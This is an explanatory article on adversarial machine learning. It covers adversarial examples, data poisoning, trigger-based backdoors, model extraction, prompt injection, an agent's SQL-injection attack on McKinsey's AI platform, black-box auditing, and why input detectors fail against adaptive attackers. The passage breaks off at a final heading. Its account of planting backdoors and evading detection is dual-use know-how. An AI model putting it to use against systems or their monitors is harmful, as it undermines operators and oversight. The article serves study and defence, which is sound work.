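# Why statistical attacks on AI systems are hard to detect, and how black-box models hinder auditing and tracing

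## How attacks on learned behaviour differ from attacks on software

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks that exploit what an AI system has learned from data, and of defences against them. A conventional cyberattack needs a fault in a program, a stolen password or a badly configured server. A *statistical exploitation attack* needs none of these, because it exploits patterns that a model has learned from its training examples while the code around the model runs correctly. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the current taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), makes the same distinction and leaves break-ins to the underlying computers to ordinary cybersecurity. It reports more than 11,000 preprints on adversarial machine learning between 2021 and July 2024.

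Attacks on learned behaviour are hard to detect because no program malfunctions and the logs may not record an intrusion. They are also hard to investigate afterwards, because outsiders can rarely inspect a commercial model and even its makers can explain little about what its parameters compute.

### Training, loss and the test score

Take a program that has to name road signs in photographs. Nobody knows how to write down rules that pick out a stop sign in rain, at dusk and half behind a branch, so the developer collects photographs instead and pairs each with the right answer. The model is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers, its *weights*. At the start the weights are random and the answers are worthless. The developer also needs a measure of how wrong an answer is, the *loss*: close to zero when the model gives the right sign a high probability, large when it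 gives the right sign a low one. Training means lowering the average loss. With $x$ for a photograph, $y$ for its correct label, $\theta$ for the weights, $f$ for the model and $L$ for the loss, the goal is

$$\theta_\star = \arg\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\, L\big(f(\theta,x),\,y\big)$$

The $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average over all the labelled photographs that might occur. The developer has only a sample of them, and for a neural network the exact minimum is usually infeasible to compute, so the developer accepts weights that are good enough. The common method is *gradient descent*, in which a program sets the weights and no person chooses any of them individually. For every weight, the program calculates whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss on a batch of examples. It then shifts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this a very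 large number of times.

Language models are trained in much the same way. Each example is a stretch of text, the right answer is the next token (a word or part of one), and the loss is large when the model gave that token a low probability.

The developer tests the model on photographs held back from training and counts the correct answers. These photographs come from the same *distribution* as the training photographs, meaning they have the same sorts of camera, road and weather in about the same proportions. A test score of 99% means that the model errs on about one in a hundred photographs from that distribution. An attacker's photographs don't come from it, so the score gives very little information about how the model will handle them.

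### Four kinds of attack

An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has altered, often slightly, to make a model get it wrong. Vassilev and colleagues list well-known cases, including stop signs that classifiers mistook for speed-limit signs and people whose glasses caused a system to misidentify them.

*Data poisoning* happens earlier. The attacker adds or alters training examples so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. Spam filters were a target as early as 2008. A filter learns from mail that people have sorted, so a sender who controls part of that mail can influence what the filter later blocks.

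A *backdoor* is behaviour planted in a model that appears only in response to a *trigger*, which can be a word, pattern or situation. An attacker can plant one by poisoning the training examples or by changing the model's weights directly. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a talk from Sandia National Laboratories (Kegelmeyer, 2023), describes a case of the second method, in which Irad Zehavi and Adi Shamir edited a face-recognition network so that it mistook new photographs of Morgan Freeman for Scarlett Johansson 91.51% of the time. The trigger was Freeman's face. The network's overall accuracy was still 99.35%, so a buyer who checked only that score would have accepted the model.

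*Model extraction* copies a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. For example, a customer who pays for translations by the query could collect enough of them to train their own translation model. The NIST taxonomy uses the term more widely, for any attempt to extract information about a model's design or weights. Sometimes the copy is close to perfect. *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (Spring, Galyardt and colleagues, 2020) cites work that rebuilt a model to machine precision from carefully chosen queries.

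Adversarial examples and extraction require only a way to send inputs to a finished model, while poisoning requires some influence over the training data. A backdoor introduced through poisoned data requires both, since the attacker has to plant it during training and supply the trigger later.

### An SQL injection beside an adversarial example

Programs use a language called SQL to query databases, and SQL injection has been a familiar attack for nearly thirty years. Suppose a website's search box pastes whatever the visitor types into a database command. A visitor who types a fragment of SQL instead of a name can get the database to run it, and may then read or change private records.

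An investigator can trace this flaw to a specific line of code, and the same text triggers it every time. The repair is a parameterised query, which keeps the command separate from the visitor's text so that the database never interprets the text as an instruction. The investigator can then resend the hostile text, confirm that it is treated as an ordinary failed search, and check the rest of the code for the same mistake. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C writes that SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010 and are now rare in websites.

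When a pattern on a stop sign fools an image classifier, the camera still works, the code runs as its programmers wrote it, and the weights are the ones that training produced. There is no faulty line of code to find because, as Ben Dickson explained in The Next Web's *Adversarial attacks are a ticking time bomb, but no one cares* (2021), the weakness is spread over thousands or millions of parameters. The error is also inconsistent, since a pattern that fools the classifier from one angle may fail from another or in different light.

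The nearest thing to a patch is *adversarial training*, in which the developer generates adversarial examples, labels them correctly and trains the model on them as well. This readjusts all the weights and makes the model more robust against examples of that kind. However, the developer cannot then run the check that settled the SQL case. Testing the retrained model on the old stickers shows only that it resists those stickers. Other patterns may still work, and there are far too many to try.

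Attacks on language models can look like attacks on software, which has confused many engineers. In *prompt injection*, an attacker hides instructions in text that a model will process, such as a line in a job applicant's CV telling the model to approve the candidate. This is an altered input, so it belongs with adversarial examples, but it also resembles SQL injection. David C thinks the resemblance is dangerous. A database engine handles commands and data differently, and programmers can enforce the difference with parameterised queries. A language model receives a single sequence of tokens and predicts the next one. Nothing in that process inherently separates instructions from data, so an equivalent of the parameterised query would have no separation to enforce, and he thinks it quite possible that no complete fix will ever exist. He advises restricting what the surrounding system can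 do, on the assumption that some injections will succeed.

### VU#425163: an adversarial weakness filed as a vulnerability

Security teams have an established routine for software flaws. Somebody reports one, an analyst scores its severity, the vendor issues a patch, and customers scan their machines and install it. In March 2020 CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates this routine, applied it to an adversarial weakness in classifiers trained by gradient descent. According to its vulnerability note VU#425163, an attacker who can influence the items to be classified can force such a model into arbitrary mistakes. In the cases CERT/CC knew of, this took from seconds to weeks of ordinary computing time.

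For an input $x$ that the trained network labels $y$, the attacker can find an $x'$ that differs from $x$ by less than some $\epsilon$ and receives a quite different label $y'$. The note calls this $\epsilon$ "arbitrary", but it cannot be arbitrarily small, because a standard network's outputs change continuously with its input. Any photograph that the network classifies without a tie therefore has a region around it, perhaps a very small one, where the label stays the same. This region is often so small that a person cannot see the difference between $x$ and an $x'$ just outside it.

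The rest of the note is strange compared with an ordinary vulnerability note. Under "Solution", CERT/CC states that it is unaware of any specific practical solution. It recommends adversarial training, which makes attacks harder but is not guaranteed to stop them, together with the usual layers of protection around any software. It warns that other proposed defences, such as pre-processing the data, fail against an *adaptive attacker*, who knows the defence and designs the attack around it. CERT/CC notified no vendors because the note describes no particular product. The severity score is 0 because all the fields used to calculate it are blank.

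Spring and two others who had worked on the note, joined by April Galyardt, then considered what would follow if the flaw received a CVE identifier, the catalogue number security teams use to refer to a specific vulnerability. They first calculated its severity score, which the standard formula bases on a reasonable worst case. An attacker might force the mistake over a network, automatically, without logging in or needing help from a user, and the classifier might be steering a car. That case scores 10.0, the maximum. Spring and colleagues did not believe the score and suspected that the formula was at fault, because an algorithm could be used in almost any product, which makes its reasonable worst case hard to define.

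The cryptographic algorithm MD5 has a CVE identifier and a standards body responsible for it, but gradient descent has no owner to notify about a flaw. No list exists of the products that depend on it, and vendors seldom disclose their algorithms. Ordinary vulnerability scanners look up a product's version number, but a scan that simple is unlikely to work for a weakness of this kind. Under the CVE rules, how identifiers are assigned also depends on whether a secure alternative exists. Floating-point arithmetic has well-known errors and well-known ways of coding around them, so each program that mishandles them can have its own identifier. Researchers knew of no secure way to train by gradient descent, which suggested a single identifier for every affected system, open for an unknown length of time.

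Under a literal reading of the rules, the flaw qualified for a CVE identifier. Several CERT/CC analysts still preferred to treat it as a general category of weakness, partly because many organisations have policies that require them to promptly fix every flaw with a CVE identifier, and this one had no patch to install. The paper does not resolve the disagreement.

A vendor can take responsibility for a weakness in a learned model and ship a repair, as Apple did with CVE-2019-8760, a flaw in Face ID that it fixed, in its own words, by "improving Face ID machine learning models". But Apple released no details, so outsiders cannot tell what changed in the models or whether a close variant of the attack would still work. Vassilev and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the widely used learning algorithms still lack information-theoretic security proofs, and that many defences are in use because they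 appear to work.

The exercise did turn up one useful bridge between the two fields. In CERT/CC's definition a vulnerability lets somebody violate a security policy, so a classifier needs a policy before it can have a vulnerability, and Spring and colleagues suggest that acceptable error rates might serve as one. For anything that sorts harmful items from harmless ones, two rates matter most:

$$\text{false positive rate}=\frac{\text{harmless items flagged}}{\text{all harmless items}} \qquad\qquad \text{recall}=\frac{\text{harmful items caught}}{\text{all harmful items}}$$

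A detector's recall means little without its false positive rate, since a detector that flags everything has perfect recall. Even when both rates are good, most alarms can be false if hostile queries are rare. Suppose that 100 out of a million daily queries are hostile, and that a detector has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%. It catches 90 hostile queries and flags 9,999 harmless ones, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real. Both rates, like a test score, are also averages over a particular stream of inputs. An attacker who sends many inputs of a normally rare kind can make the error rates in use very different from those the developer measured.

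### Schneier's objection

The cryptographer Bruce Schneier argues in his 2020 essay *Attacking Machine Learning Systems* (Schneier on Security) that attackers are more likely to get into most of these systems through insecure software than by manipulating learned behaviour. Researchers had made a 3D-printed turtle that a classifier recognised as a gun from every angle. Someone who broke into the computer could swap the labels "gun" and "turtle" instead. That would be far easier, and it would work just as well on a classifier with perfect resistance to adversarial examples. Likewise, a thief who could copy a model through thousands of careful queries would do better to steal the file. Schneier compares this to cryptography, where academics break ciphers but practical attackers mostly bypass them by exploiting the software, the network and the people.

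Spring and colleagues point out that the most popular threat models limit the attacker to tiny changes to keep the mathematics tractable, whereas an intruder with write access to a file can change all of it. Kegelmeyer calls most early work on adversarial examples unrealistic because it assumed that the attacker knew all the model's parameters and controlled every pixel.

A recent case fits the objection. In February 2026 an automated agent from the security firm Codewall attacked Lilli, the internal AI platform of the consultancy McKinsey. According to The Decoder's *An AI agent hacked McKinsey's internal AI platform in two hours*, the agent used an SQL injection to gain read and write access to the production database. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* adds that the database held 95 system prompts, the standing instructions that control how the platform behaves, and that the agent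 could have rewritten them. An intruder could therefore have changed the AI's behaviour for tens of thousands of consultants without any adversarial machine learning. Codewall sells this kind of testing, and the analyst Edward Kiledjian thinks it probably found a serious flaw and overstated what it had demonstrated. Still, the flaw had a location and a cause, and McKinsey patched it within a day of learning of it.

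Schneier's objection concerns which attacks are likely, but a likely attack with a known fix may be less of a problem for a defender than an unlikely attack without one. He also concedes that attacking through the model is much safer than hacking the computer it runs on, because the attacker is using the system as intended, if for unintended purposes, and that such attacks may scale better than breaking into machines one at a time. He compared the field with cryptography and predicted that the science would settle down and leave the surrounding software as the weakest link. On the evidence of the 2025 taxonomy, which records impossibility results for common defences as well as the missing proofs, that has not happened. A monitoring system can also look for an intruder in a database because no customer should be there, whereas sending a photograph to a classifier is normal use of the service.

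### Two meanings of "black box"

People call AI models black boxes for two separate reasons. One is restricted access, where the model runs on somebody else's computers and outsiders can only send it inputs. The other is *inscrutability*, the difficulty of saying what a model's weights compute, even for somebody who has them all. A ten-line formula behind a web form is closed but easy to understand with the code, while a large neural network that anyone can download is open but still inscrutable. Most leading commercial models are both closed and inscrutable, and a contract, regulator or court can grant access to them but can't explain what their billions of weights compute.

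*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) sets out a scale of access for auditors. *Black-box access* means being able only to send inputs and see outputs. *White-box access* means being able to run the model and read its weights and internal activations, the intermediate values it computes between input and output. There are levels in between, such as seeing the probability that a language model gave to each token. An auditor can also have white-box access in effect, without being able to copy the model, by running any analysis on machines that belong to the *operator*, the organisation that runs the model and controls what the auditor sees.

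*Outside-the-box information* covers training data, code, logs and documents about how the operator made and deployed the model. White-box access does not include it, so a person who downloads a model often has all the weights but no training data. An auditor may also have documents without the weights. The NIST taxonomy uses "white-box" slightly more broadly, for attackers who also know the training data. When Casper and colleagues surveyed practice in January 2024, the publicly known outside audits of proprietary systems had involved black-box access and limited documentation.

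Kegelmeyer advises buyers of machine-learning systems to insist on both the training data and white-box access, and to inspect what they get, though he cautions that "tools are scarce." He also warns that whatever helps an inspector tends to help an attacker. For example, if a military system that distinguishes friend from foe reports its confidence for every category, an attacker may be able to use those figures to reconstruct sensitive training images. If it reports only "enemy tank", that risk shrinks, but the user can no longer tell whether the model gave "bus of school kids" a probability of zero or 20%.

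## Why models trained on data can be exploited

Training lowers a model's average error, but an attacker needs only particular inputs on which the error is large. A model with a very low average error can still fail on inputs very close to almost every input it normally handles. Attackers can also exploit the training process, because a model can learn a rule from a few examples, and that rule may have no visible effect on the rest of its behaviour.

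### Average error and worst-case error

In the average loss that training lowers, $\mathbb{E}_{x,y}[L(f(\theta,x),\,y)]$, each photograph $x$ appears exactly as the camera took it. Now let an attacker alter every photograph slightly before it reaches the model. If $\delta$ is the alteration and $\epsilon$ is the largest size allowed, an attacker who always finds the most damaging alteration raises the average loss to

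$$\mathbb{E}_{x,y}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} L(f(\theta,x+\delta),\,y)\Big]$$

Researchers who study image classifiers often measure $\delta$ by the largest change to any one colour value in the picture. A common limit is 8/255, about 3% of the full range, which is often too little for a person to notice.

The second loss is never smaller than the first, because the attacker can choose to leave the photograph unchanged. A model that scores badly on the test therefore can't be robust, but one that scores well may still have a large second loss, because the test covers only one point in the region around each photograph and the maximum can lie anywhere in it. Even a photograph of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 colour values, so an attacker who can only move each value up or down by the full amount has more than $10^{924}$ alterations to choose from.

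Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, measured the gap on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of photographs of that size in ten classes. They attacked one network with ordinary training and one with adversarial training:

| Correct answers on test photographs | Unaltered | Changes up to 3/255 | Up to 8/255 | Up to 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.1% | 3.7% | 0.7% | 0.7% |
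| Adversarial training | 87.8% | 83.2% | 61.6% | 14.2% |

A developer who looked only at the first column would choose the wrong network for any use where attacks matter.

The figures in the other columns are upper bounds on the share of photographs that no attack can make the model misclassify. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli explain in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) that nobody can search the whole region around a photograph, so researchers run strong attacks and count the photographs the model still classifies correctly. A stronger attack that nobody has found yet could lower that count.

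### A small change to a thousand inputs

The gap doesn't require a neural network, as Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy showed in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). A linear classifier multiplies each input value by a weight, adds up the products, and gives one answer if the total (its score) is above zero and the other if it is below. Take a classifier with 1,000 inputs whose weights are all either 0.1 or −0.1, and change every input by 0.01. Each change moves the score by 0.001, up or down. An attacker who knows the weights can choose the directions so that all the changes push the score the same way:

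$$1000 \times 0.1 \times 0.01 = 1.0$$

With random directions, most of the changes cancel out. The typical size of what remains grows only with the square root of the number of inputs:

$$\sqrt{1000} \times 0.1 \times 0.01 \approx 0.03$$

If ordinary inputs score about 0.5 above or below zero, the attacker can reverse the answer for every one of them. A random change would need to be about sixteen times its typical size to do the same, and the chance of that is below one in $10^{54}$. A tester who adds random noise will therefore conclude that the classifier is stable, which is true in nearly every direction. But the attacker can compute the exceptions from the signs of the weights in a linear classifier, or approximate them from the gradient in a neural network.

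The problem gets worse as inputs get larger, because the ratio of an aligned change's effect to that of a typical random change is the square root of the number of values in the input. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so an aligned change has about 388 times the effect of a typical random one.

Goodfellow and colleagues found the same contrast in practice. A linear model that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s had an error rate of 1.6%, which rose to 99% under aligned changes that left the digits readable. They also tested defences for a neural network that, with ordinary training, misclassified 89.4% of their adversarial digits. Training on adversarial examples reduced the error of a larger version to 17.9%, whereas training on random noise of the same maximum size left the error at 86.2% for one kind of noise and 90.4% for another.

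The linear account explains how many tiny changes to an input can add up, but it is incomplete for deep networks because it assumes that they behave almost linearly close to any given input. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this assumption by calculating exactly where a network's response bends along a straight line of inputs. The original input and its adversarial version lay on different linear pieces, and the response bent more often in the adversarial direction than in a random one.

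The arithmetic also doesn't account for whether the correct answer changes. If the true rule used the same weights as the classifier, the aligned change would alter the correct answer too, and the classifier would make no mistake. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) states that adversarial examples exist for a linear classifier when its weights and those of the true rule point in sufficiently different directions, even if the classifier separates the classes by a wide margin. The next question is why training on correctly labelled data would produce weights that differ so much from those of the rule people use.

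### Predictive patterns that people do not perceive

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that the data contain patterns which really do predict the label and which people can't see. They call any number that one can compute from an image a *feature*. With two classes labelled $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, a feature $g$ is useful if it tends to agree with the label, and robust if it still does so after the worst small change:

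$$\text{useful: } \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\big[y\,g(x)\big] > 0 \qquad\qquad \text{robust: } \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} y\,g(x+\delta)\Big] > 0$$

A useful feature that fails the second condition is called a *non-robust feature*. Ilyas gave Communications of the ACM an example of a robust feature and a non-robust one. A floppy ear still indicates a dog after small changes to its pixels, but a very faint pattern that indicates the class is easy to hide or replace with another class's pattern. Ordinary training uses both kinds of feature because each lowers the average loss.

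The main experiment started with the CIFAR-10 training photographs. The researchers altered each one imperceptibly so that an ordinary network put it in a different class, then changed the label to match. In one version, the new class depended on the old one, so every dog might be labelled "frog". To a person, the whole training set looks mislabelled. The researchers then trained a new network on these pictures and tested it on unaltered photographs with correct labels.

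A network that had learned from visible shapes would call dogs frogs and score close to zero, while guessing would score 10%. The new network scored 43.7%. When Ilyas and colleagues chose the new classes at random, which made the visible shapes uninformative instead of misleading, it scored 63.3%. A normally trained network scored 95.3%. On a version of ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs, the corresponding figures were 64.4%, 87.9% and 96.6%. Crawford and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment and got 33.4% and 62.0%, compared with the original 43.7% and 63.3%.

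The network that scored 43.7% can only have learned to recognise real dogs from the imperceptible alterations, so those alterations must contain patterns that also occur in ordinary photographs of dogs. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) draws the same conclusion and suggests that people may miss such patterns because their eyesight is limited or because they cannot take in fine detail spread over a whole image.

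An altered photograph can contain real evidence for the wrong class. The model needs the same kind of evidence for its normal accuracy, so a defender who removes it also makes the model less accurate. Haohan Wang and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University filtered the fine detail out of images and found that networks then performed worse, as Communications of the ACM describes.

Ilyas and colleagues also tried the reverse. They rebuilt the training photographs to contain mainly the features an adversarially trained network uses, and ordinary training on the rebuilt set produced a fairly robust network. The benefit was limited. In Crawford and colleagues' replication, such a network got 42.2% right under changes of up to 3/255, far above the 3.7% in the table, but only 2.0% at 8/255. They think robust features are partly built from non-robust ones, so a network can learn the non-robust ones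 again even from cleaned data.

### Replies to Ilyas and colleagues

In August 2019 the online journal Distill published several replies together with the original team's answers. Gabriel Goh showed that in the experiment with random labels, a small alteration can make a visible feature correlate very slightly with the new label, even though it can't turn a dog's ear into a frog's leg. A network could learn from that correlation. In *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues agree, and say this was a main reason for the version in which every dog is labelled a frog. In that version the visible features strongly indicate the wrong class, so a slight correlation with the new label can't explain the 43.7% accuracy.

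Eric Wallace argued in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* that the second network might simply be copying the first through its labels, as happens in model extraction. He showed that networks can learn from another model's mistakes in other settings. Engstrom and colleagues accept that a kind of copying takes place, but point out that the result holds when the second network has a different architecture. The copying must then transfer the features the networks use, and these would not help the second network on new photographs unless they were predictive.

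*Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) poses the most serious challenge. Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that deceive one network and contain no useful features. They fooled that network 98.6% of the time, about as often as ordinary attacks, but caused the same mistake in a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for ordinary attacks. When he repeated the relabelling experiment with them, the new network learned to label dogs as frogs and got 2.5% of normal test photographs right.

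Nakkiran also built a problem with no hidden patterns. The images are almost entirely black or almost entirely white, with slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A simple rule is robust to changes of 0.9 to every pixel, on a scale where black is −1 and white is +1. But when he trained a network until it fitted 99.9% of the training labels, including the wrong ones, a change of 0.01 was enough to reverse its answer on almost every test image. Stopping the training early gave a robust network.

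Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had claimed only that some adversarial examples come from useful features, and that fixing defects in models will therefore not eliminate the problem. Both sides' experiments support this weaker claim.

Crawford and colleagues have since measured how common the two kinds are. They trained four more networks that differed from the attacked one only in their random starting weights, then checked whether each altered photograph also changed those networks' answers. They counted a photograph that barely affected the other networks as an *adversarial bug*, a weakness specific to one set of weights. By their loosest threshold, bugs made up 64.3% of successful attacks when changes were at most 1/255, and 0.2% when changes were at most 8/255.

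Slightly rotating, cropping, flipping or recolouring a photograph restored the correct answer for 85.7% of the examples that Crawford and colleagues built to be bugs, but for only 4.5% of ordinary adversarial examples. Detecting attacks this way takes little compute, but it works best on a kind of attack that becomes rare once the attacker can make slightly larger changes.

### Competing explanations from 2025 and 2026

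*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) offers a rival explanation based on *superposition*, in which a layer represents more features than it has units by giving them overlapping directions. This works well as long as only a few features are active at a time. But the overlaps cause interference, and an attacker can slightly activate many overlapping features so that the interference adds up, much as in the thousand-input example.

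In small artificial networks that represented 100 features with 20 units, Gorton and Lewis found that more superposition generally made a network more vulnerable, and that adversarial training reduced superposition. In ResNet18, a real image classifier, they could test only whether robustness affects superposition, and could measure superposition only indirectly. They take seriously the possibility that superposition is the main cause of vulnerability but don't claim to have shown this. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) concludes that superposition is sufficient but not necessary for vulnerability, and presents it as a complement to existing explanations.

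In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) tries to connect this account to the one from 2019. He gave a small network 30 strong features and 70 weak ones, which stood in for non-robust features. Adversarial training made the network drop exactly those 70, even in settings where ordinary training kept all 100. But he had made the strong features 30 times as large as the weak ones, and it is unknown whether the features of real photographs divide so clearly into strong and weak.

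Salvatore and colleagues studied the set of all images that a network assigns to a class with more than 90% confidence, most of which are meaningless to people. They estimated the set's dimension, which is the number of independent directions it extends in. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the set had about 3,060 dimensions out of a possible 3,072, while natural photographs of a class had between 10 and 20, depending on the method. A set that extends in nearly every direction comes close to nearly every image, so a small change to a picture of a dog can always make the network confidently classify it as a cat. Across 18 networks, the more robust ones had smaller sets, although even the most robust still had around 250 dimensions by one method. This is a correlation, and they derive the link from dimension to vulnerability only for a simplified shape.

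The same pattern appears in CLIP, which learns by matching images with captions rather than from a fixed list of classes. The vulnerability therefore extends beyond supervised learning, in which each example comes with a correct label. This holds even if non-robust features are useful only in supervised learning, as argued in 2023 work cited in *Natural Jammers* (2026). *Natural Jammers* also reports that non-robust features can mislead ordinary models on unaltered photographs, so tracing a mistake to such a feature does not show that anyone attacked the system.

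None of these explanations is generally accepted, and several could be true at once. Most of them trace the cause to something that ordinary training produces or relies on, which is hard to remove without also affecting the model's performance.

### Rules learned from a few examples

Poisoning and backdoors use a different property of training: a few consistent examples can change the model. A model needs this property to be useful, because much of what people want from it is rare, such as an uncommon road sign, a little-known town, or a technical term that appears in a handful of documents. Attackers can exploit it because training cannot distinguish a rare fact from a planted rule.

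A small extension of the linear classifier shows why a planted rule can leave normal behaviour alone. Add one input $t$ that equals 1 when a trigger is present and 0 otherwise, and give it the weight $v$:

$$\text{score} = w\cdot x + v\,t$$

Suppose 100 of a million training examples contain the trigger, and the attacker has given them all the same label. Gradient descent changes $v$ only in response to examples where $t$ is not zero, so the other 999,900 have no direct influence on it. The 100 have only a weak effect, but they all push $v$ in the same direction, and it grows until the classifier gives the attacker's answer whenever the trigger appears. On an input without the trigger, the extra term is $v \times 0$, so it adds nothing to the score. The planted examples also shift the ordinary weights $w$, but only a little, because the other examples far outnumber them. Results on a test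 set without the trigger will therefore barely change.

A real network has no input reserved for the trigger, so it must recognise the trigger using weights that it also uses for other things. Superposition may make this easier, since rarely active features seldom interfere with others, and a trigger appears very rarely. Zehavi and Shamir showed that such a rule can coexist with normal behaviour in a face-recognition network, although they added it by editing the network, not through training data.

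Networks can fit exceptions. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes a test in which a network received random labels for a set of training images that it could not learn robustly. It fitted nearly 100% of those labels, even under attack. Its robustness on the test set followed the same course as with correct labels, so the test results did not reveal the random labels. Shuffling the labels of an equal number of learnable images did severe and obvious damage. A planted rule should, if anything, be easier to learn than random labels because it is consistent. Finding out how few poisoned documents are enough to plant such a rule in a language model requires experiments on poisoned training data.

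Poisoned examples don't need wrong labels. Nakkiran pointed out that the relabelling experiment also works in reverse. If an attacker imperceptibly alters every CIFAR-10 training photograph towards another class and leaves the correct labels in place, the trained classifier should shift its answers by one class about 43.7% of the time, calling cats birds and dogs deer. Someone who checked every photograph against its label would find nothing wrong. Nakkiran derived this figure from Ilyas and colleagues' results without running the attack, and few attackers control an entire training set.

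### Why attacks transfer between models

An adversarial example made for one model often works on another that a different team trained separately. Goodfellow and colleagues gave this as a reason to doubt that adversarial examples are random faults, since two networks with different random starting weights would be unlikely to have the same faults. Ilyas and colleagues attribute it to the data. Models trained on similar photographs tend to learn similar non-robust features, so a change that manipulates those features affects both models.

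"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" tested why attacks transfer between networks by training five kinds of network on photographs altered using a single ResNet-50, with every dog relabelled as a frog. The better a kind of network learned from these photographs, the more often attacks on the ResNet-50 also worked on it. Networks learn almost nothing useful from Nakkiran's artificial bugs, and those bugs hardly transfer, which fits the same trend. In the superposition account, correlations in the data constrain how features overlap, so networks that learn from similar data develop similar interference.

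Transfer weakens the protection an operator gets from keeping a model's weights secret. An attacker can prepare inputs on a different model, possibly one obtained through model extraction, and send the operator only the finished inputs. The operator's logs would then contain none of the trial and error that might have revealed the attack earlier. Transfer is unreliable, however. Even when new networks had the same design and training data as the original, Nakkiran's ordinary attacks caused the intended mistake 52.1% of the time under a limit on the change to each colour value and 82.5% under a limit on the total change. Adversarial training also reduces transfer. In Goodfellow and colleagues' experiment, examples made for the original network misled the adversarially trained one 19.6% of the time.

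### Robustness in 2026

Image classifiers have improved a great deal since 2014 but are still easy to attack. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks them by how many photographs they classify correctly under a standard set of strong attacks. Salvatore and colleagues studied networks from the leaderboard, including one from 2023 that classified 71.07% of CIFAR-10 images correctly when attacks could change each pixel value by at most 8/255 of its range. It failed on almost three in ten small photographs after changes that people barely notice, even though it had only ten classes to choose from. Salvatore and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that neural networks are still nowhere near as robust as human vision.

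Even this protection depends on the attacker staying within the limit used in training and testing. In Crawford and colleagues' table, doubling the limit from 8/255 to 16/255 cuts the adversarially trained network's accuracy under attack from 61.6% to 14.2%. Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on unaltered photographs, from 94.1% to 87.8%. Ilyas told Communications of the ACM that this loss is not necessarily bad, since the lower figure may be a more realistic estimate of performance if people expect a model to recognise images the way they do. But *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) reports that medical images also contain predictive patterns of this kind, and in a hospital the lost accuracy could mean missed diagnoses.

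Language models are harder to grade on the same scale. An attacker can add whole sentences or pages to a prompt, so there is no natural equivalent of the 8/255 limit used for images, and a percentage score depends heavily on which attacks the tester tried. Salvatore and colleagues expect the geometry to be similar to that of image models, with an enormous number of meaningless token sequences that all lead a model to the same next token. They cite 2024 work in which such sequences got better grades from language models used to mark answers. A complete defence is no more likely than it is for images, given David C's view that prompt injection may never be fully fixed.

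## Detecting manipulated inputs and query campaigns

Many researchers have built detectors for altered inputs so that the system can reject them. This looks easier than classifying every altered photograph correctly, which nobody has yet trained a classifier to do.

An *input detector* computes a score for each input and rejects the input if the score passes a threshold. The score might measure how unusual the network's activations are compared with those for training photographs, or how much the answer varies when random parts of the network are switched off. A stricter threshold raises both recall and the false positive rate. No threshold works if altered and ordinary inputs get the same scores, so a detector needs a measurable difference between them that the attacker cannot remove.

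### Ten detectors and the properties they relied on

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) re-examined ten such detectors, from the first seven papers to propose them, on CIFAR-10 and MNIST, a collection of small grey images of handwritten digits. Six of the ten did much worse than their designers had believed, even when the attacker didn't know about the detector. None withstood an adaptive attacker. Five added no protection, three added a little, and two helped only on simple images.

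One detector relied on altered digits containing more of certain kinds of pixel variation that ordinary digits almost entirely lack. Carlini and Wagner repeated the test, found the same difference, and traced it to the images' borders. The makers of MNIST had centred each digit in a slightly larger frame, so the border pixels are nearly always exactly zero, whereas typical attacks leave faint values there. The detector was picking up a quirk of the dataset, and the difference vanished on CIFAR-10.

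Another design was based on the assumption that altered photographs produce unusual activations in the network's last hidden layer, but on CIFAR-10, 80% of the altered photographs scored as more typical than the originals. Detectors that were themselves neural networks were the least effective. One of them caught 99% of simple attacks, but on a stronger attack that was not designed to evade it, the best version Carlini and Wagner could train had a recall of 81% and a false positive rate of 28%. They also tried a statistical test that compares batches of images, but it found no difference on CIFAR-10 even with batches of 10,000.

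The most successful design ran each input through the network many times, with different units randomly switched off, and rejected inputs whose answers varied. It caught 95% of attacks on CIFAR-10 when the attacker was unaware of it. An adaptive attacker still succeeded 98% of the time, although the changes to CIFAR-10 photographs had to be about five times as large, which was still too small for people to see. Carlini and Wagner considered this the only design they had not completely broken.

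"Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected" concluded that no known property inherently separates adversarial examples from ordinary images. Later work by Ilyas and colleagues makes this less surprising. If an altered photograph of a dog contains patterns that also occur in ordinary photographs of frogs, a detector has little evidence that the photograph was altered.

Carlini and Wagner also recommended that designers test against adaptive attackers and report recall at a false positive rate of 1%. Accuracy alone is not enough to judge a detector, because one with 60% accuracy might catch many attacks with no false alarms, or it might reject a large share of ordinary images. Most of the papers they examined followed none of their recommendations.

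### How a detector yields a slow classifier

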